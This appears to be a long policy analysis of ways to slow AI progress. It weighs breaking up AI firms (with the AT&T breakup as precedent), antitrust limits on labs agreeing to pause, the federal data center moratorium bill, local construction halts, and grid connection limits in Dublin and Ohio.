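The government sued AT&T again in 1974, and this time AT&T agreed to a breakup. On January 1, 1984, its local networks became seven independent regional companies. AT&T kept Western Electric, the long-distance business and most of Bell Labs. The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks, and they could buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

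*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) uses patents to measure innovation. It compares 232 technology groups in which Bell received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with 6,144 related groups in which Bell received fewer. Patenting followed nearly the same trend in both sets until the breakup was announced in 1982.

From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 1,065 more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicted, an increase of 19% (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). Companies with earlier patents accounted for 63% of the increase, and companies without any accounted for the rest.

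Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated the effect on Bell itself by comparing its patent record with a mix of other companies' records, weighted to match Bell's before the breakup. IBM made up 49% of the mix, Kodak 40% and General Electric 11%. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this benchmark, a drop equal to 24% of Bell's earlier average. But they filed about 16 more patents a year than a similar benchmark among the most cited in their fields.

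The drop in Bell's patents may be overstated. On the day AT&T agreed to the breakup, the government dropped an antitrust case against IBM. If that led IBM to file more patents, the benchmark for Bell was too high. Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation, since companies can file more of them without inventing more. But Watzinger and Schnitzer found that research spending in telecommunications rose as well. They also found a 15% increase in oil-related patents after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911.

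A monopolist can have good reasons to hold back its inventions. In 1934 a Bell Labs engineer built an answering machine, but AT&T kept it secret because managers feared customers would make fewer calls if someone might record them. Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023) add that Finns could buy cell phones two years before Americans, although Bell had developed many of the underlying technologies.

### What happened to Bell Labs

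In Noahpinion's *Would breaking up Google really do any good?*, the economist Noah Smith argues that the breakup of AT&T effectively ended Bell Labs. Telephone profits had paid for the lab's long, risky projects, and without them the major inventions stopped. Smith worries that breaking up Google could make online advertising slightly cheaper but lose the United States its lead in AI. He would rather have courts ban specific practices, as they did with Microsoft.

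His account and the patent evidence cover different periods. Watzinger and Schnitzer's data end in 1990, when Bell Labs was still producing important research. AT&T spun off most of the laboratory in 1996 as part of Lucent, an equipment maker that cut research heavily after the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s. The breakup could therefore have brought a burst of innovation from competitors and then a slow loss of basic research. Nobody knows how long Bell Labs would have thrived without the breakup, since cell phones and the internet would have weakened AT&T's monopoly anyway.

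Schnitzer and Watzinger argue that breaking up today's technology companies could speed up innovation, as the 1984 breakup of AT&T did, if the companies control facilities that rivals need and if rivals are ready to enter the market. AT&T's local networks were the only way to reach most American homes. Google is one of several companies that rent out AI compute, and its competitors already have customers and leading models, so splitting it would probably release fewer held-back ideas than the AT&T breakup did.

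The lost research could also be harder to replace. A small company in 1984 could design a better telephone or modem and sell it, while a new frontier developer needs billions of dollars of chips. For both reasons, splitting Google from DeepMind is less likely to speed up innovation than the AT&T breakup was. But DeepMind's rivals are much closer behind than Bell's were, which limits how much the field would lose if DeepMind slowed down.

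### Whether market power speeds up AI

Goldstein and Salib oppose antitrust measures against AI developers because they expect them to reduce innovation. They first reject the claim that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of producing a given quantity, a natural monopoly means that

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Goldstein and Salib argue that training a model, though expensive compared with answering a question, is a small expense compared with demand. In their example, a company spends about $1 billion on training and $5 billion on answering users, and takes in more than $10 billion. Several companies can cover their costs in such a market.

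Competitors can also save money by waiting. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. At that rate, a company would pay about 35% of the original cost after waiting one year and about 13% after two. Their example is DeepSeek's V3, which outperformed GPT-4 with a training run that cost about $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. A later imitator also wouldn't have to repeat all of DeepSeek's other research.

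Goldstein and Salib then argue that some market power may be useful. Economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize, showed that companies need the prospect of temporary monopoly profits to invest in new products. With too little competition, though, they have little reason to improve. Innovation is therefore highest at a moderate level of competition. Goldstein and Salib think AI may be close to that level, with about four leading developers that profit from each advance for a few months until others catch up. They would leave the market alone for now.

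Someone who wants slower AI could draw the opposite conclusion. If innovation is at its peak, any change in concentration slows it, whether from splitting developers or merging them. But small changes near a peak make little difference. Going from four leading developers to five might hardly affect the pace. A large effect would require something close to a monopoly or a market too crowded for anyone to profit from research.

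Goldstein and Salib take no position on that use of their argument. They are sympathetic to slowing AI for safety but treat it as a separate question from market power. They leave out vertical integration, so they don't assess separating a cloud company from its AI lab. But they mention that Google's move into chips created a challenger to Nvidia, which suggests that integration can increase competition as well as reduce it.

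### Combining developers while separating suppliers

*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, by the research group AI Impacts, considers which market structure would make slowing AI easiest. The group favors horizontal integration, which combines competitors, such as two model developers. It opposes vertical integration, which combines stages of a supply chain, such as chips and models.

Its example is an industry with one company at each of five stages: making GPUs, maintaining operating systems, collecting training data, training base models and fine-tuning them. If any of the five became alarmed, it could slow the others, which would have no competitor to turn to. No single company could stop progress, since there are other ways to improve AI. In a fully integrated industry, any such slowdown would depend on one company's caution.

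Separating Google from DeepMind would only partly create this structure. DeepMind would have an outside supplier that could refuse to provide compute for a dangerous training run, but DeepMind could then buy the compute from Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle. A refusal would stop the run only if all the cloud companies joined in or the supplier had no real competitors. ASML and TSMC come closest to having no real competitors, and no frontier developer owns either of them now.

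The split might also undo some of the horizontal integration that AI Impacts favors. If Google rebuilt its own laboratory, there would be one more developer, and a slowdown would require one more company's agreement. Having only one company at each stage would require mergers among the leading developers, which competition authorities would normally oppose.

AI Impacts assumes that a company with the power to slow others would be willing to use it. But suppliers have strong reasons not to. Google expects at least $121.3 billion from Anthropic, and if it cut Anthropic off, Google would lose revenue and probably breach a contract.

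### Antitrust limits on agreements to pause

A split would also change which decisions to slow down are legal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one company for this purpose, so Google and DeepMind can now decide together to delay a model. If they became competing developers, an agreement between them to do so could be illegal.

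Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they treat some agreements as illegal per se, whatever their justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that an agreement to pause could be one of these, because agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example.

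The question became more pressing in 2026, when Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead analyzes a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until researchers have dealt with the danger.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit to a pause. If each decides independently to pause, there is no agreement and little risk, but any of them can resume at will. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the plan is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still limits what another can produce. A formal pact among the developers is the riskiest. Felstead notes that the features that would make a pause work,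 such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

Safety might not be an accepted defense even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, reasoning that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition serves the public better. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the market. Even so, a developer's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of lawsuits, including claims for triple damages and cases brought by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

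The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have been reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and could say when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. That would reduce the uncertainty, but it wouldn't bind the states or private plaintiffs. Congress could remove most of the uncertainty by requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds, since companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring with one another. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

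## Halting data center construction: the federal bill, New York and Singapore

Unlike a breakup, a halt on data center construction would limit where companies can put new chips. The broadest proposal, a bill in the US Congress, would stop work on AI data centers across the country until Congress regulates AI. A year-long national halt could delay AI by a few weeks to a year, depending on what it covers and how much algorithms can improve without more compute. The halts that states and towns have adopted are much narrower, and companies can often avoid them by building elsewhere.

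### What the federal bill would stop

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version (H.R. 9442) in June.

Under the bill, a site is an AI data center if it develops or runs AI models "at scale," a phrase the bill doesn't define. A site also counts, whatever its purpose, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. Adjoining buildings with the same owner count as one site, so a company couldn't avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a campus into smaller sites.

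Any site that matters for frontier AI would exceed these limits. OpenAI's data centers had a total of about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, 95 times the 20-megawatt threshold, and one rack of Nvidia's 72-processor system draws more than 100 kilowatts. But in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, objects that ordinary cloud and corporate data centers often have the same features, so the definition covers them too. She notes that AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025.

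From the day the bill became law, no construction or upgrading of AI data centers could "commence or proceed." Crews would have to stop work at half-built sites, but finished sites could keep running. The bill doesn't define upgrading, but its definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing old racks with new ones probably counts. This matters because companies can add compute without putting up a building. If a new chip does twice as much computing as an old one on the same electricity, a company that replaced all its chips would double its compute, which equals six months of growth at a rate of 4x a year.

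The Department of Energy would enforce the halt. It could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines. The department would also publish quarterly reports on each data center's finances, energy and water use, emissions and jobs. Those reports would give the public a much better record of American AI infrastructure than it has now, even if Congress later dropped the halt.

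The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI use to any country without laws comparable to those required to end the American halt. The United States itself would not have such laws when the bill passed, and few if any other countries would, so the ban would at first cover nearly the whole world.

How well the export ban worked would depend on whether it covered chips made abroad with American technology, as the rules on China do. If it did, companies couldn't install chips meant for Texas in Malaysia instead. If it covered only goods leaving American ports, it would miss most AI chips.

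### What would end the halt

The halt would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and met certain conditions. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and make sure that AI companies' wealth reached the public. They would also have to ensure that new data centers created union jobs and did not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. Nearby communities would have to be able to veto new data centers.

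Only the requirement for federal approval directly concerns the safety of AI models. Purser argues that tying so many problems to one measure makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. The conditions on jobs are especially hard to meet, since no government knows how to guarantee that a new technology won't displace workers. If read strictly, they could keep the halt in place for many years. But Congress would decide whether a law met the conditions, and it could repeal the halt without meeting any of them.

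### The sponsors' reasons

The federal bill's sponsors want to slow AI, unlike most people who campaign against data centers. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes the aim as slowing AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up." Ocasio-Cortez cited surveillance, sexual deepfakes, higher electric bills and the "existential harm" that AI poses to society.

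The bill's findings consist mostly of warnings about AI. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. They also quote a call by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and executives who expect AI to eliminate much white-collar work. The findings mention electricity once, in a passage on the data center that Meta is building in Louisiana.

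The bill's findings also cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporters of a slowdown, and note that both made their support conditional on other countries slowing down too. Hassabis's condition also included other companies. The bill would halt American construction whether or not anyone else joined, and it relies on the export ban to hold other countries back.

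### Prospects after the November elections

The bill began with little support. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed no cosponsors for the Senate version in April. The House version had 15 sponsors, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Neither version has left committee.

In November 2026 Democrats won a large majority in the House and took control of the Senate. Two weeks later a group of House members and members-elect urged Congress to pass the bill, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The group included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which controls which bills reach the floor. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) notes that Frank Pallone, the top Democrat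 on the committee that has the House bill, has also called for a national moratorium. He isn't a sponsor of the bill.

The bill still looks unlikely to pass before 2029. Both versions expire when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In the Senate, opponents could block the bill unless 60 senators voted to end debate. President Trump, whose administration promotes data center construction, could veto it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

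### How much a 12-month halt would delay AI

If compute alone drives progress, a year in which no developer gained any compute would delay AI by a year. Frontier developers would probably find some extra compute, though. Consider a developer that has 100 units of compute and would normally have 400 a year later. During a halt on construction it might gain

- 30 units by outbidding other users for existing chips,
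- 30 by replacing the oldest 30% of its chips with new ones that do twice as much on the same power, and
- 40 at new sites abroad.

The developer would end the year with 200 units. That is half the normal growth on a logarithmic scale, so it would be six months behind. If the law also banned new chips at existing sites, the developer would have 170 units and be about seven months behind. If an effective export ban closed off sites abroad as well, the developer would have 130 units and be almost ten months behind.

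The 30 units from other users are plausible for the industry as a whole. For the five largest developers together, they would be less than a third of the compute other users had at the end of 2025.

The table shows the delay from different kinds of 12-month halt, depending on what drives algorithmic progress. The last row assumes that a halt on permits sets developers back by a quarter of a year's growth, because they could still build on land that already has approval.

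| What the halt covers | Compute alone drives progress | Labor alone improves algorithms | Labor alone, after AI has doubled the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No developer gains any compute | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Construction, upgrades and exports, as in the bill | 10 months | 5 months | 2.5 months |
| Construction only | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| New permits only | 3 months | 1.5 months | under 1 month |

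A halt on construction would have an effect within weeks, because some data center is always about to open, but a halt on permits would have little effect at first. The largest sites take just under two years to build, so sites that already had permits would keep opening for most of that time, and the shortage would appear only after the halt had ended. By then, companies would have had more than a year to find other locations. They could also collect permits beforehand if they saw the halt coming.

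The supply of memory limits chip production until at least 2027, but a national halt on data center construction would quickly become the tighter limit. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone exceeds all the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, and existing American buildings couldn't hold that many new chips.

The length of the delay would depend on what happened to those chips. If companies stored them, they would have a huge compute overhang when the halt ended. They could also spend the year ordering transformers and building power plants, which the bill doesn't forbid. They would still need buildings before they could install everything, so catching up would probably take a year or more.

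Chip buyers might also cancel their orders, since stored chips lose value quickly. Memory makers would then sell more to phone and computer companies and might postpone new factories. That would leave less hardware to install after the halt, so the delay would last longer. Buyers would be more likely to cancel if they expected a long halt, and the bill's conditions give them reason to expect one.

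Some people who want to slow AI think the bill would achieve little. They argue that a year without construction might delay frontier models by only months, because developers would do better research with the compute they had. They also argue that lobbying would get the halt repealed early. The table's right-hand columns support their estimate of the delay, while the left-hand column would support the sponsors. The difference between the columns depends mainly on whether AI researchers can keep improving algorithms when compute is scarce, and METR's evidence from Anthropic doesn't settle that.

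### New York's order

New York was the first state to impose a halt. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62, which directs the state's environmental department to stop processing certain permits, such as those for air pollution and wetlands, for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), a law firm's guide, shows that the order is narrower than the statewide moratorium described in news reports. It doesn't affect local building permits, and projects can go ahead if they need no discretionary permit from the department or if their permits were already complete.

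The pause lasts until the state finishes a study of data centers' environmental effects. The order sets no deadline for the study, but Governor Hochul's office expected the pause to last up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). In June, the legislature had passed a stricter one-year halt on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Hochul's office said that bill needed more work, and she issued the order instead.

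The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. These exemptions make sense for a law about electricity and water, but they make the order less useful for slowing AI, because a developer might argue that a site where it trains experimental models is a research facility.

Companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid by May 2026, with more than 8 gigawatts of those requests arriving in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). That is a lot compared with the 30 gigawatts that AI data centers had worldwide, but companies often request far more power than they end up using, and New York had not attracted the largest sites. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted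 development at $10 billion, about 1.3% of what Epoch AI expected the hyperscalers to invest in 2026. Some of those projects will resume or move.

### Maine, local bans and ballot measures

In April 2026, before New York acted, Maine's legislature approved an 18-month pause on data centers over 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She objected that lawmakers had refused to exempt a project in Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that Maine did end its tax incentives for data centers, and counts 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict new data centers.

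At least 100 localities have approved halts, according to Brookings. Voters added many more restrictions in the November 2026 elections, siding against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. The other results included new zoning rules, requirements for voter approval and defeats for measures that supported data centers. Nine of the 40 measures were nonbinding.

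Eleven of the seventeen bans were in Ohio, where land and power have attracted many projects. Most cover a single town or township, and together they leave most of the state's land open to data centers. A voter-approved ban lasts longer than a council's moratorium because future councils usually can't overturn it.

### Canceled, delayed and moved projects

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI company 10a Labs, tracks local opposition to data centers. Its *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of the year. In the second quarter it counted 45, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Those 45 were more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

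These figures combine cancelled projects with delayed ones. They are also a poor measure of AI's growth, because a company whose project fails in one town may build the same capacity in another. Cancellation, delay and relocation have very different effects on compute.

A canceled project reduces compute only if nobody builds a replacement. In Monterey Park, California, the investment firm HMC StratCap withdrew its data center proposal in March 2026, and voters banned such facilities there three months later, *Governing* reported. The firm's money and any chips its tenants would have bought remained available for other sites.

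Delaying a data center reduces the compute available for as long as the delay lasts. This applies to many of the projects waiting for permits in New York, though their owners can put chips elsewhere in the meantime.

Moving a data center project may cost the builder almost nothing. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives the example of an xAI project that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, and went just across the state line to Mississippi, which made no difference to the air Memphis residents breathe. The institute concludes that local halts need to be backed by a national one, so that builders can't choose the town with the weakest rules.

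A rough calculation suggests that the local halts may have little total effect. Opponents blocked or delayed about $198 billion of projects in the first half of 2026. If half of this was only delayed and companies replaced half of the rest elsewhere, the lasting loss would be about $50 billion, or $100 billion over a full year at the same rate. That is 13% of the hyperscalers' expected investment in 2026. If it meant 13% fewer new chips in use, it would equal about four weeks of growth at 4x a year. Even that is probably too high, since companies would spend the money for these projects over several years and memory limited the number of chips anyway.

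Local opposition could still become a larger obstacle. The number of opposition groups more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, and Data Center Watch later counted 843 of them in 49 states. If the easiest sites run out, developers will take longer to replace each site they lose to opposition.

### Lawsuits over local halts

Builders have sued to protect projects that began before a halt. In November 2026, about 80% of voters in Trenton, Ohio, approved a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts. The real estate company Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data center there, reportedly for Amazon. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that Prologis sued within days of the vote. The company says that it has spent more than $42 million and that the city approved its plans in 2025.

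Its argument rests on vested rights, the principle that an owner who has valid permits and has spent heavily on a project may finish it under the old rules. Officials in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, followed similar reasoning without a lawsuit in November, when they approved a data center under the old zoning rules because its developers had applied before the city tightened them.

Courts have ruled both for and against developers contesting data center moratoriums. A North Carolina judge exempted a 750-megawatt project from Chatham County's one-year halt after its developer had spent $11 million, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. The project was intended for cryptocurrency mining, not AI. According to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge, partly because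 the developer had been inconsistent about what property right it was claiming. The developer may file again.

Other cases are pending. The developers of a 100-megawatt project have sued Gibraltar, Michigan (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*). A company is demanding $30 million from DeKalb County, Georgia, which it accuses of encouraging its plans for years before imposing a halt (WSB-TV, 2026, *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium*). The threat of a suit may be enough to deter a small government. Legal challenges have made it harder for counties in rural Texas to slow data centers (Arauz Peña, 2026, *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*).

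If builders keep winning these cases, local halts, like halts on permits, will stop later projects but not the ones that would add compute in the next year or two.

The federal bill would face a different legal test, because it expressly stops projects already under way. Owners could argue that the government had taken their property and owed them compensation. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically require compensation. That ruling would help the government defend a short halt, but a halt with no end date that left buildings half-finished would be harder to defend, and any compensation owed would be very large.

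### Singapore's pause and the boom next door

Singapore is the best-known test of where construction goes during a halt. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and reopened applications on a small scale in 2022. In 2023 it awarded only about 80 megawatts of new capacity to four groups of companies.

Much of the growth went to Johor, the Malaysian state about a kilometer away. Johor had almost no data centers in 2019. By 2024, industry estimates put its capacity at about 1.6 gigawatts, including sites that companies were still building or planning. Singapore, long the region's main hub, had about 1.4 gigawatts in operation. Purser adds that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

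Johor's boom had causes besides Singapore's pause. Land and power were cheaper there, and growth accelerated after 2022, when demand for AI was rising everywhere and Chinese companies wanted to rent Nvidia chips outside China. Some of the planned sites may also never open. The 1.6 gigawatts are therefore an upper limit on the construction displaced from Singapore. Still, Johor's pipeline was 20 times the capacity Singapore released in 2023, so even a small part of it would have made up for the lost construction.

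Purser expects an American halt to have the same result, with data centers going to countries with weaker environmental rules. But the United States has about three quarters of the world's advanced AI chips, so it is much harder to replace than Singapore. If new chips were divided the same way, other countries would have to install four times as many as planned to make up for a complete American halt.

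Purser cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. That increase is less than twice what OpenAI alone added in 2025. Foreign governments would speed up their plans if American demand moved abroad, but new sites need buildings and power, so a 12-month halt could end before most opened.

Johor took several years to grow into a major hub, so displacement would matter most in a long halt, and the halt under the federal bill could last that long. The bill's export ban is meant to prevent displacement, and Singapore had no similar measure. Purser thinks the ban would be a mistake. She argues that American control over advanced chips could help win an international agreement on AI safety, and that the bill would use up that influence by demanding that other countries adopt American labor and environmental policies. Like the existing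 controls, the ban could also bring Chinese chipmakers more customers.

Builders can relocate much more easily within the United States. Training a model doesn't require a site near its users, so a developer can move from New York to Texas with little loss. Purser warns that halts in Democratic states would push data centers toward conservative areas with looser rules. The November votes complicate that prediction, since many of the new bans are in Republican parts of Ohio and Kansas.

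### Whether the bill makes AI safety a partisan cause

Some critics think the small delay matters less than the risk that a halt led by Sanders will persuade Republicans that AI safety is left-wing environmentalism under another name. Politicians who dislike regulation could then use that association against more precise rules, such as tests for dangerous models or an international treaty. These critics also think that some popular complaints about data centers, especially about water, are wrong, and that safety advocates will lose credibility by repeating them.

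Purser shares part of this concern. She thinks a halt led by progressives could turn AI safety into a cause of the left just when it needs support from both parties. But she also thinks the bill might prompt Republicans, many of whom had followed the Trump administration on AI, to develop their own views. She would rather Congress protect employees who report dangers and fund an AI safety institute with the power to test frontier models.

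One reader of Purser's article replied that the bill builds a coalition, because people who worry about electricity prices or their jobs may listen to arguments about AI's dangers from politicians who take those worries seriously. The reader compared this to the movement for more housing, in which libertarians, property developers and socialists work together although some of them detest one another.

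Events since the spring partly support each side. Every sponsor of the House bill is a Democrat. But Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for a data center moratorium in November, after his party's losses, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). He has also investigated OpenAI and asked who is liable when AI agents go out of control, so he connects data centers with AI's risks much as Sanders does. Republican Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas supports local moratoriums, and Representative Nancy Mace has backed one in South Carolina.

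Opposition to data centers therefore extends beyond the left. Cohen (2026) argues in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* that it can unite rural and urban voters from red and blue areas, though she presents this as a way for Democrats to win elections. The issue could still become partisan if Democrats campaign on it nationally.

The coalition's larger weakness may be that its members want different things. Hawley cosponsored the GRID Act, which would require data centers to have their own power sources. Republican Senator Jon Husted of Ohio proposed making technology companies pay for the power generation and infrastructure they need. His bill stalled in the Senate, but Trump said he would have signed it. If such a law satisfied the voters who care mainly about their electricity bills, the people who want slower AI would lose most of their allies.

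## Limiting electricity for data centers: Dublin and Ohio

A government or utility can keep a data center from opening, even without banning construction, by refusing to connect it to the grid. Grid companies in Dublin and Ohio did this for several years. Data centers in both places kept growing because companies still had contracts signed before the limits, and some found other sources of power. To slow AI, a limit would have to cover a large area and include electricity that data centers generate themselves.

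### How a data center gets power

A developer asks the local utility for a connection, stating where the site is, how much power it needs and how quickly demand will grow. Engineers then simulate the grid at peak demand to see whether the new site would overload any lines or transformers. If it would, the utility estimates what upgrades would cost, and the developer decides whether to go ahead. Construction starts once the two sign a contract.

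Utilities mostly handle grid connection requests in the order they arrive. Because a request costs little, developers often file several for one project and keep whichever succeeds. When a project drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it in the queue. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that data centers had asked the main Texas grid for 143.5 gigawatts by October 2025, although total demand there had never exceeded 85.9. According to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, the studies also tend to assume that every site draws its maximum power at once, which makes the necessary upgrades look larger.

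American utilities generally have to serve every customer in their territory, but they can delay a connection while they study or expand the grid. State regulators can overrule them or set conditions. A developer that generates its own power avoids this delay, but it usually needs an air-quality permit and a gas pipeline, so officials can still block the project.

### Dublin's limits on new connections

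Data centers' share of Ireland's electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 14% in 2021, according to the country's statistics office. By then EirGrid, which runs the national grid, had contracts to supply data centers with about 1,800 megawatts and applications for roughly 2,000 more. Ireland's total demand peaked at around 5,500 megawatts.

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid companies to judge each data center's application to connect by whether the local grid had spare capacity, whether the data center would have its own generation or storage, and whether it could cut its demand during shortages. The grid around Dublin had little spare capacity, and EirGrid indicated soon afterward that it didn't expect to connect more data centers there until about 2028.

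Existing contracts stayed in force, and data centers' share of Irish electricity reached 22% in 2024. Data centers used nearly 7,000 gigawatt-hours that year, an average of about 800 megawatts. That was less than half the capacity they had under contract in 2021, so they could keep growing for years without new connections.

Some developers planned to run their data centers on gas instead of connecting to the electricity grid. In 2022, the government declared that such sites were against national policy because they would make Ireland's climate targets harder to meet.

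In December 2025 the regulator replaced the case-by-case approach with a general rule. A new data center must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the capacity it requests, and must offer that power to the wholesale market. Within six years, it must also cover 80% of its annual consumption with new Irish renewable energy. The rule lets companies connect to the grid again if they can afford to build power plants.

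Neither policy could have had much effect on frontier AI. The 1,800 megawatts under contract in 2021 equal 6% of the world's AI data center capacity at the end of 2025, and much of the contracted power is for ordinary cloud computing. Companies could also build elsewhere in Europe.

### AEP Ohio's halt and the tariff that replaced it

AEP Ohio, the state's largest electric utility, stopped accepting new requests from data centers in March 2023. About 600 megawatts of data centers were running in central Ohio, and the utility had agreed to connect another 4.4 gigawatts by 2030. Utility Dive reported that companies had inquired about 30 gigawatts more, which would have required new high-voltage lines. AEP Ohio argued that its duty to serve customers didn't extend to connections that would be unreasonable for everyone else.

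In May 2024 AEP Ohio proposed special terms for data centers, to keep other customers from paying for lines that went unused. The utility and the state's consumer advocate later supported one settlement, while Microsoft, Google and Amazon backed another. On July 9, 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio adopted the settlement AEP Ohio supported and ordered the utility to lift the halt (PUCO, 2025). The new tariff took effect two weeks later.

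It applies to new data centers of 25 megawatts or more. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets out the main terms:

- A developer must control a specific site and pay $10,000 to $100,000 for a study.
- The contract runs for eight years after a ramp-up period of up to four years.
- The customer pays for up to 85% of its contracted capacity even if it doesn't use it. A 200-megawatt site would pay for at least 170 megawatts after ramping up.
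- A customer that cancels, or delays by more than a year, reimburses the full cost of building its connection.
- Customers must put up collateral worth half of their minimum payments, unless they have strong credit ratings and large cash reserves.

The exemption from collateral favors the hyperscalers, so these terms are hardest on small developers that hope to find a tenant later.

### How far requests fell

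Developers withdrew most of their requests once they had to pay for a study and commit to a contract. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* gives the figures for the last two stages in the table.

| Stage | Data center demand |
|---|---|
| Inquiries before the tariff | about 30,000 MW |
| Formal study requests, summer 2025 | 13,023 MW at 36 sites |
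| Signed contracts, February 2026 | 5,642 MW |

The 30 gigawatts of demand had come from only 50 customers. More than half of the demand disappeared at each step, and 81% overall. A utility official attributed the drop to "tire kickers" leaving, according to *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026).

The speculative share was probably lower than 81%, because some serious developers may have disliked the terms or faced too long a wait. AEP (2025), the utility's parent company, expected demand from the 13 gigawatts of study requests to start arriving only in 2031. Other developers may have gone to Texas. T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026) reports that AEP's contracts with large customers there grew from 13 to about 36 gigawatts in the months before February 2026, though nothing shows that these were the same projects as in Ohio.

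The original 30-gigawatt figure is also disputed. In *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (Evans, 2026), the head of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association says that AEP used the figure in the media but never in planning, and that it hasn't lowered its actual forecast. Lovins (2025) gives a precedent for such inflated expectations, the American coal industry's 1999 claim that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020.

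The halt lasted 28 months, but it probably delayed AI by much less. Before the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts, 20 times what central Ohio's data centers were using when the utility proposed the tariff. In July 2025 Meta said it expected to open its first gigawatt-scale AI site in New Albany, near Columbus, in 2026. The pipeline company Williams planned gas plants there to supply Meta directly.

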